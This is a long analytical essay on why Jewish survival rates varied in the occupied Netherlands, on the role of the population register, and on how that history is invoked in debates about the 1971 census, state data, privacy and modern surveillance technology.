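| Amsterdam | 77,252 | 25.3% |
| The Hague | 13,829 | 35.4% |
| Utrecht | 1,908 | 45.9% |
| Enschede | 1,264 | 52.1% |
| Tilburg | 326 | 63.9% |

Croes and Tammes looked for causes by testing several factors at once in the 47 municipalities with at least a hundred Jews. Fewer Jews survived where more of the local policemen were pro-German, which they measured by the number dismissed after the war. Fewer also survived where Catholics and Protestants kept more strictly apart, as shown by how seldom they married each other. Survival was higher where more of the inhabitants were Catholic and where more of the Jews had converted to Christianity. Croes suggests that converts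 had friends among both Jews and Christians and could find help for other Jews as well as themselves. He was puzzled that fewer people survived in places where the deportations began later.

Other factors that historians had thought important made no measurable difference. Survival was no lower in towns with a pro-German mayor or in towns where many people had voted for the Dutch Nazi party in 1939. Croes and Tammes also tested deference to authority, which they measured by how faithfully local Christians voted for their own church's party. Towns where they voted more faithfully had more survivors, the opposite of what Blom and Moore's arguments suggest. But voting as the minister advised is a poor measure of how readily a clerk or a householder would obey a German order, so this result is only weak evidence against their view.

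Croes uses the same local figures to dispute the argument about exemptions. More than 93 percent of the Jewish Council staff and relatives who were still exempt in April 1943 lived in Amsterdam, yet survival was also low in places with few exemptions. De Haan points out that Amsterdam lowered the national survival rate and that its losses were similar to those of Antwerp, where 35 percent of the Jews survived. That makes the Dutch rate look somewhat less exceptional, but by Croes's figures a little over a third of the Jews outside Amsterdam survived, compared with about 60 percent in Belgium as a whole.

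Bakker credits the officials for the relatively high survival rate of Jews in Enschede. The historian Marjolein Schenkel, whom Croes cites, instead thinks that German roundups in the region in 1941 alarmed both Jews and non-Jews, who took precautions earlier than people elsewhere. If Schenkel is right, Enschede resembled Belgium, where open violence had the same effect.

### What differences between towns can show

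Croes argues that the almost complete registration of Jews cannot explain the low survival rate in the Netherlands as a whole, because officials registered Jews in the same way everywhere while survival rates differed widely from place to place.

A good population register can lower survival everywhere without explaining why survival differs between towns. Suppose that with a poor register, 80 percent of the Jews in one town would survive, because the police are reluctant and many households will hide a stranger, while 40 percent would survive in another. If both towns instead have an excellent register that halves everyone's chance of survival, the rates fall to 40 and 20 percent. The first town's rate is still twice the second's, and the register explains none of that difference, because both towns have the same one. Yet in each town, half of the people who would have survived with a poor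 register are killed.

Croes and Tammes had data only from towns with the register, so they could not measure its effect on survival. Survival rates of 40 and 20 percent, for example, are equally compatible with a register that halved survival and with one that had no effect. For the same reason, they could not measure the effect of anything else that all Dutch towns had in common, such as Seyss-Inquart's administration.

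Croes's figures do refute the stronger claim that Jews were doomed once they had registered. Clerks in Enschede registered Jews in the same way as clerks elsewhere, and half the Jews there survived. Croes writes that registration could at best make the persecution easier to carry out, which is a much more modest and more defensible claim than his conclusion.

The Security Police did demand their lists at different times in different provinces, but an early list had no obvious effect on survival. In Overijssel, Zeeland and Zuid-Holland, which they asked first, 43, 56 and 32 percent of Jews survived. In Limburg, which they asked nine months later, 49 percent survived. This is a weak test, though, because the police had all the lists well before the deportations began.

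Measuring the register's effect would require comparing the Netherlands with similar places that had no such register. Belgium and France are the closest comparisons, but they also differed from the Netherlands in their occupation regimes, their police, their Jewish populations and the timing of resistance. Three countries are too few to separate the register's effect from the effects of these other differences, and no one has reliably estimated its size. The argument that the register raised the death toll therefore rests mainly on how the deportations worked, since summonses and evening arrests required correct addresses.

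### The hunt for people in hiding

Croes prefers another explanation, that the Security Police and their Dutch helpers were unusually good at finding Jews in hiding. Earlier estimates of how many were caught relied on the register of *Straffälle* (punishment cases) at Westerbork, which was incomplete. It lists 285 cases from Rotterdam, although the police there caught at least 897 Jews in hiding. In Amsterdam the Dutch police arrested about 6,000 Jews, and the Henneicke Column, 54 Dutch Nazis working for bounties, caught about 8,370 more, but Westerbork recorded only 5,094 punishment cases from the city. Nobody knows how many of these people had been in hiding. Croes estimates that at least 28,000 Jews hid in the whole country and at least 12,000 of them were caught. In Belgium, where about as many hid, at most 8,240 were caught.

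Griffioen and Zeller think 12,000 is too high. They suspect the figure comes from the punishment cases, which also included Jews arrested for breaking the curfew, travelling without a permit or not wearing the star. They put the share caught at about a third.

Even on Croes's figures, the hunt for Jews in hiding explains only a small part of why a larger share of Jews were killed in the Netherlands than in Belgium. About 43 percent of those in hiding in the Netherlands were caught, against at most 27 percent of the 30,000 in Belgium. At the Belgian rate, some 4,300 fewer people would have been caught in the Netherlands. That is about 3 percent of the country's Jewish population, while the gap between the two countries' death rates is about 35 percentage points. The share who hid matters far more. It was a fifth of the Jews in the Netherlands and, by the same estimates, nearly half of those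 in Belgium.

The local statistics also support Croes only partly. Survival was lower in the Groningen district, which had the most violent Security Police office, than in districts with moderately violent offices. But it was higher in the districts of Amsterdam and The Hague, whose offices hunted hardest, than in those where the hunt was moderate. Croes suggests that the police may have concentrated on areas where the ordinary deportations had gone less well. His most persuasive example is the province of Utrecht, where just over half the Jews survived. The hunt there started late, and it was carried out mainly by loosely supervised Dutch detectives, who let many Jews go, sometimes for money.

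Croes is right, though, that Jews were not simply passive, since large numbers hid from the first weeks of the deportations.

### Did refugees survive by staying off the register?

Seltzer and Anderson write that Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, and that the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registration. If so, comparing the two groups would help show how registration affected survival without the problem of comparing countries, since both lived under the same occupation.

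The evidence doesn't support this. About 14,500 of the 140,001 Jews in the registration were German citizens, so refugees did register in large numbers. Croes found no difference in survival between German and Dutch Jews nationwide. German Jews had a higher survival rate in Amsterdam, perhaps because some held posts on the Jewish Council and could protect others for a time. Jews of other nationalities had the highest survival rate.

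Croes's data start from the registration lists, so the study cannot rule out that a few refugees escaped by never registering. But avoiding registration can't explain cases where immigrants on the lists survived more often than their Dutch neighbours. Tammes (2017), in *Surviving the Holocaust*, cites several such results. In one analysis, immigrants had better chances than Jews born in the Netherlands, especially among men, among children and in Amsterdam. In Limburg, Polish Jews survived most often and German Jews least often. Seltzer and Anderson may therefore be partly right about who survived, but their explanation has no support. A more likely explanation, which Tammes mentions, is that immigrants better understood what the Nazis intended and were quicker to hide or flee.

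### Neighbours and churches

Recent research focuses less on national character and more on individual people and streets. In *Surviving the holocaust*, Tammes traced more than 77,000 Jews from an Amsterdam list of May 1941 through several records of victims and survivors, and found a death rate between 74.3 and 75.3 percent, with hardly any difference between men and women. Earlier studies that Tammes reviews found better chances of survival for the highest social classes in Utrecht and Groningen, for Jews married to non-Jews in Groningen, and for Jews with non-Jewish connections in Amsterdam. All these people were on the same kind of list, but money and friends could help them leave the address recorded there.

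In *Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide* (2016), Braun studied where such help came from by mapping the addresses of 93 percent of Dutch Jews and the locations of churches. He found that Jews were more likely to evade deportation if they lived near a church of the local religious minority. Catholic churches had this effect in Protestant regions and Protestant churches in Catholic ones, which suggests that a church's minority status mattered more than its doctrine. In *Protectors of Pluralism* (2019), Braun argues that members of a minority can organise in secret because they are more committed and keep more to themselves, and that their leaders sympathise with other groups under threat. He found the same pattern in Belgium.

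In *Protectors of Pluralism* (2020), a review of Braun's book, Tammes considers the idea worth pursuing but questions how Braun tested it. The fact that Jews lived near a minority church doesn't show that its members rescued them. Braun also left out local factors such as the share of collaborating policemen and the date when deportations began. In *Associating Locality-Level Characteristics With Surviving the Holocaust* (2019), Tammes had examined local conditions for about 118,000 Jews in 102 municipalities, a larger scale than in earlier work. The review's most serious objection is that it is hard to say who the local minority was in cities such as Amsterdam, where more than half the country's Jews lived. There, 22 percent of the inhabitants were Catholic, 21 percent were Dutch Reformed and 35 percent belonged to no church.

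## How the case became a warning about state data and AI surveillance

After the war, the Dutch drew one practical lesson from the occupation, to do without compulsory identity cards. In *Ecce homo* (2014), an essay on how states register people, the historian De Graaf writes that keeping the duty to carry a card was politically out of the question, and that a duty to identify oneself returned only in 1994. The population register stayed, including its entry for religion. Most people gave little thought to state data until the 1971 census, the country's last.

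### The census of 1971

CBS, the Central Bureau of Statistics that Methorst had once directed, planned the census for 28 February 1971 and intended to process it by computer for the first time. The questionnaire had more than ninety questions, with the respondent's name and address on the cover page. Refusal was punishable by fourteen days' detention or a fine of 1,000 guilders. Around the same time, a government committee proposed a central register that would give every resident a number.

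Opponents soon brought up the war. According to CBS's *Census forms burned in the street*, the press campaign began on 17 October 1970 with an article by Martin van Amerongen in *Vrij Nederland*, a weekly that had started as a resistance paper. He wrote that the wartime conscription of workers and the persecution of the Jews had run flawlessly "thanks to the well-oiled machine of our population registry". One poster gave the interior minister a Hitler moustache. A humanist youth centre sold yellow stars under the slogan "It's happening again". Lau Mazirel, a lawyer who had helped plan the 1943 attack on the Amsterdam registry, also opposed registration after the war.

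The government made concessions in response to the comparison. On 12 February a minister promised that officials would delete details about vulnerable groups after six months and would not prosecute children of Jews or resistance fighters who refused to take part.

But the war was only one reason for the protest against the 1971 census. The Committee for Census Vigilance, which led it, argued that the count was unnecessary, that questions about belief, disability and income were too personal, that nobody could answer anonymously, and that computers were "people-sorting machines". Jan Holvast, a former member of the protest committee, later explained the revolt in the magazine Computable without mentioning the war. He attributed it to compulsory participation, the names on the forms and a distrust of state power left over from the 1960s. A Utrecht thesis, *The 1971 Census*, compares the mood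 with other scares about new technology. The protest probably drew its images and much of its moral force from the occupation, but its immediate objections were to the names on the forms and the use of computers.

Reports of the number of refusers vary widely. CBS received no answers from almost 300,000 people, 2.3 percent of the population. Most of them had been out, and just over 23,000 refused. The economist Cramer, in *De Volkstelling van 2001*, gives 35,000. De Graaf puts the refusers at 250,000. That number probably includes people who were not at home, because it is close to Holvast's figure of 268,000 for everyone who did not take part, for whatever reason.

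The protesters won politically. Holvast's *De Volkstelling van 1971* calls the dispute the first broad public debate about intrusions on privacy. Trial counts showed that people were still unwilling to take part. The government held no census in 1981, and parliament repealed the census law in 1991. A state commission began work on a privacy law in 1972, but the law took effect only in 1989.

The outcome was odd given the history the protesters had invoked, because the population registers the Germans had used survived the protest. The committee had argued that CBS didn't need a census because these registers already held excellent data. CBS now produces its census tables by linking government files. For 2001 it started from the sixteen million records in the municipal registers and added tax, insurance and survey data, matching people by their social security and tax number. Cramer remarks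 that statisticians, who used to promise to use people's answers only for statistics, could now promise instead not to bother them, because they already know everything.

This did not worry Holvast. After 1971 CBS adopted a rule that its statisticians may receive administrative data but may never pass statistical data back. Cramer trusts CBS to keep its files secret, but observes that linking them breaks the basic principle of using information only for the purpose it was collected for. He adds that the police have little need for the statisticians' files, since they can usually ask for the original government records.

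Religion also stayed on file much longer than some accounts suggest. The 1971 census still asked about it, and the register kept the entry until 1994, according to Cramer, although Seltzer and Anderson write that the Dutch removed it from both shortly after the war. JTA's *Dutch Ministry Asked to Omit Religion from Population Registry* (1977) reported that in January 1977 the association of Dutch municipalities asked the government to drop the entry, calling it a potential threat to life and citing the occupation. The immediate cause was that Arab countries had begun to demand certificates of non-Jewish origin from Dutch visa applicants. Even without an invasion or a change of government, Dutch town halls could have supplied this proof from their own files.

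### The case among other cases

In 2001, the statistician Seltzer and the historian Anderson used the Netherlands as one case in a wider argument about the misuse of population data. They sort data into three kinds by how a persecutor can use them. Macrodata are totals for large areas, such as provinces, and help with propaganda and general planning but seldom with finding anyone. Mesodata are figures for areas small enough to guide an operation on the ground, which may mean a whole village but only a district or block in a city. Microdata identify a particular person as a member of a vulnerable group. Seltzer and Anderson add that a statistical office's staff and expertise can also be misused, and Lentz supplied a great deal of both.

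They list ten documented cases of misuse or attempted misuse. Six are from the Holocaust, including those in Germany, Poland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The others are the removal of American Indians from their lands, the internment of Japanese Americans, the forced migrations in the Soviet Union and the Rwandan genocide of 1994. In Rwanda, Belgian colonial officials had used a population register in the 1930s to fix who was Hutu and who was Tutsi. Local offices were still sending monthly lists, classified by ethnicity, to the capital when the killing began.

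Democracies can also misuse population data, as the United States did during the Second World War. In early 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, and sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior technical staff, to San Francisco to help with the internment. The census law promised confidentiality, but Congress set that protection aside in both world wars. In the second, the bureau's director offered to ignore it even before the bill to suspend it reached Congress.

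Seltzer and Anderson found that the officials in the twentieth-century cases were driven more by professional zeal and the chance to expand their offices than by ideology, patriotism or fear. They include Lentz in this group, which fits his unprompted offers to the Germans.

They describe five kinds of safeguard:

- A state can decline to record the sensitive fact at all.
- Technicians can survey only a sample, blur the figures or deliberately swap answers between records.
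- An office can divide control over the data. In one survey the key linking names to answers was kept in a foreign country, out of reach of domestic courts.
- The law can forbid disclosure.
- Professional ethics can give staff a reason to refuse, and a standard to rally around when the law fails.

The Dutch case casts doubt on several of these safeguards. Seltzer and Anderson mention that the Dutch now deliberately keep their register decentralised, but it was already spread over more than a thousand municipalities in 1940, and Lentz's office still assembled a central index of Jews within about a year. Legal protection does little against an occupier who can rewrite the law. A key kept abroad would be more robust, since destroying or withholding one small file is much easier than burning a building full of cards. However, while this would suit a survey, it would not suit a register that clerks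 must consult by name every day.

### "Nothing to hide"

Writers on privacy tell a simpler story, usually to answer people who say they have nothing to hide. In *If you've got nothing to hide*, the programmer Mattheij blames a single entry in the records, religion. He imagines a well-meaning civil servant adding it, and says "that little field" caused untold thousands of deaths once the occupier decided to use it. He compares the register with the files of the US Office of Personnel Management, where intruders stole the records of more than twenty million people. He argues that in both cases harmless data took on a different meaning once someone else had it.

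The digital rights group Bits of Freedom drew on the same history in a lecture in the spring of 2014, just after the EU's Court of Justice had struck down the directive that made telecom companies store customers' data. The lecture, *During World War II, we did have something to hide*, recounts the 1943 attack and uses it to argue against a Dutch law under which companies kept records of calls, internet traffic and phone locations for six to twelve months. The lecturer calls "nothing to hide" an answer for the privileged, who can trust their own government.

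Bits of Freedom also addresses the objection that Nazi comparisons trivialise the Holocaust, the concern that led the American lawyer Mike Godwin to coin his "law" about online arguments. The lecturer accepts that calling a politician Hitler is out of place, but thinks that remembering the war is pointless if nobody may apply it to current events. That is a fair answer, but the comparison still has to get the history right.

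The best-known version of this warning today comes from Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher and the author of *Privacy Is Power*. In the University of Oxford's *A ticking time bomb*, she faults the Dutch for collecting too much personal data and having no easy way to delete it in an emergency. The Nazis killed 73 percent of the Jews in the Netherlands and 25 percent in France, a difference she attributes to France not having recorded religion. She was still using the comparison in 2025, according to a forum summary of her talk *How privacy can save your life*.

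Some retellings of the story contain factual errors. Mattheij gives 104,000 as the number of Jews in the Netherlands, but that is an estimate of how many died, out of about 140,000. *If You Have Nothing To Hide*, a blog post by the VPN company Private Internet Access, quotes his passage, including the wrong figure. Mattheij also writes that nearly all of Amsterdam's Jews would have died without the 1943 attack, but the fire did not damage the index from which the Germans selected people for deportation. At least one online retelling dates the Germans' arrival to the 1930s instead of May 1940. Even De Graaf makes the register sound more like a computer than it was by saying that municipalities often kept it on punched cards. Lentz's personal cards were ordinary cards, and he proposed punched ones only for the data on Jews.

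### Testing the argument

The basic warning is that a state can collect data for harmless reasons, and someone else can later take power and use the data for a purpose nobody foresaw. People then suffer harm they would have escaped if the data hadn't existed. On this view, a state should collect less data and be able to delete what it has.

The claim that the register began harmlessly is mostly accurate. Clerks had recorded religion for decades without any plan to persecute anyone, although Methorst hoped to use the data to "improve" the population. But popular accounts tend to merge the old register with the identity card and the registration of Jews, which both came after the invasion. Officials could have kept religion out of the files before 1940, but that could not have prevented these later measures.

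The warning's account of a change of power is also accurate, but the argument doesn't depend on one. An elected government carried out the American internment, and the visa certificates of the 1970s would have used Dutch records in peacetime. Even in the Netherlands, the new rulers depended on officials who had held their posts before the war.

The usual story is most wrong about how the data was used. People were classified as Jews based on the 1941 declaration, which asked about their grandparents, not on Mattheij's "little field". The old religion entry mattered less directly. Officials could draw up early lists from it, and it gave people reason to think that the authorities would catch them if they failed to register.

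The address mattered more, because summonses and evening arrests depended on it. Yet hardly anyone regards an address as sensitive, and no government could run schools, taxes or elections without addresses. This undermines the idea that a state can make a register safe by leaving out a few dangerous entries. Seltzer and Anderson add that nobody can always know in advance which facts a persecutor will want. Some regimes have singled out people for living in cities or for being able to read.

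Nobody has reliably measured how much the register contributed to the harm. Véliz's comparison treats the whole gap of 48 percentage points between the Netherlands and France as the effect of one difference in record-keeping. It leaves out other differences between the two occupations, and it leaves out Belgium, which had an even older population register than the Netherlands but lost a far smaller share of its Jews.

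An easy way to delete the records, whose absence Véliz counts as the second mistake, would have helped only if someone had been willing to use it. In 1940 the senior civil servants had orders to cooperate, and even Posthumus's offer to make the Jewish congregation's records disappear was refused. The people with access to the files didn't yet believe there was an emergency, and by the time they did, copies existed in several places. An official would have had to delete the files before the first copy left the building, acting on a guess.

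### France without a religion entry

French censuses had not asked about religion since 1872, so France is the natural test of whether leaving religion out of state records protects people. The omission did not stop the Germans from having Jews registered. In the autumn of 1940 they ordered Jews in the occupied zone to declare themselves, and the Paris police built a card file from the declarations. French police therefore also had names and addresses for the mass arrests of July 1942.

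Cramer's objection to the Dutch memory of the war thus has some support. He agrees that the Germans made grateful use of an exemplary register, but thinks they could easily have introduced one themselves. The French case supports him on a list of Jews, but he is less convincing about a full population register. The Dutch register rested on ninety years of municipal record-keeping, and an occupier starting from nothing in 1940 would have struggled to build an equal one before the deportations began in 1942.

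Many retellings also have a French hero, René Carmille, who headed France's wartime statistical service. Edwin Black's *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001) popularized the version in which Carmille sabotaged the processing of data on Jews by making sure his machines never punched the column that recorded Jewish descent. Carmille belonged to the resistance and died in Dachau after the Germans arrested him.

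Seltzer and Anderson describe Carmille less favourably. Citing a French government commission's 1996 report, they say that he and his colleague Henri Buhle took advantage of the political climate to propose large new data collections, for both statistical and administrative use, which exposed vulnerable people to further risk. They count him with Lentz among the officials driven by zeal and opportunity, but stress that the harm connected with each man differed greatly. The two accounts can both be true, since Carmille could have proposed a dangerous system and later obstructed one use of it. But his sabotage cannot explain much of the French survival rate, because the Paris police had compiled their own file without his machines.

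### In defence of registers

De Graaf accepts much of the warning but objects to seeing registration only as a threat. She argues that from about 1800 it served the state but also protected citizens, by giving them a legal identity and a claim to protection. Seltzer and Anderson, although many of their cases are bleak, report that advocates for some minorities in the United States and Britain are among the strongest supporters of recording ethnicity, because nobody can show discrimination without figures. Prosecutors have also used population data as evidence in the trials of Nazi war criminals and in the trials for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. Seltzer and Anderson conclude that numbers and the systems that produce them are "morally neutral".

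Véliz disagrees. The summary of her 2025 talk quotes her as saying that technology is not neutral and that "to digitize is to surveil". The Dutch register partly supports both views. It served ordinary purposes for ninety years, but its makers had also designed it so that officials could find any resident quickly, and officials could use it that way no matter who gave the orders.

Cramer considers it a little unrealistic to guard one's privacy so fiercely against the state while handing so much data to banks and insurers. Véliz sees the data that companies hold as a reason to worry more. She wants to ban the trade in personal data, partly because a future regime could seize what companies have collected.

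### What newer technology would change

Véliz asks her readers to imagine a regime like the Nazis with live data on people's location, face, political beliefs and religion. Location data would have made the largest difference in the Netherlands. The register no longer showed where people were once they went into hiding, and more than half of the Jews who hid escaped capture. Phones and camera networks can track people who don't report a change of address.

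*‘Nie wieder’ also means*, a post on the Dutch writer Danny Mekić's website, links the Amsterdam register to face scans at the EU's borders, facial recognition in the street, proposed identity checks for social media and a European plan to scan private messages. It argues that such systems would expose the communications of people trying to resist a new occupier. In 1943, Dutch forgers and couriers could meet and write to each other without automatically leaving a record.

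Software can also guess facts that people never disclosed. In an example from the Bits of Freedom lecture, an employee named Ton Siedsma recorded his phone and internet data for one week, and analysts went through some fifteen thousand data points. They worked out his job, his hours and his interests, and wrote that they suspected he was a Christian, though nobody had recorded his religion. Such guesses would have threatened the people whom the 1941 registration was least able to find, those who had no congregation and no Jewish-sounding name and kept quiet about their ancestry. The guesses could not reliably have established who someone's grandparents were and would have produced false matches, though a persecutor might have tolerated those errors.

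De Graaf sees a deeper shift, from looking for a particular person to looking for anyone who fits a profile. Her starkest example is American drone strikes on people who are targeted because their behaviour matches a pattern, and whose names the attackers do not know. Lentz's system, by contrast, attached every fact to a name, and its high accuracy made it dangerous.

Automation would also affect the clerks. The 1941 registration relied on staff in more than a thousand town halls, and any of them could in principle have refused. Almost none did, so replacing them with software would have removed very little opposition at that stage. It would have mattered more later in the war, because people in hiding depended on friendly officials for blank cards and false entries.
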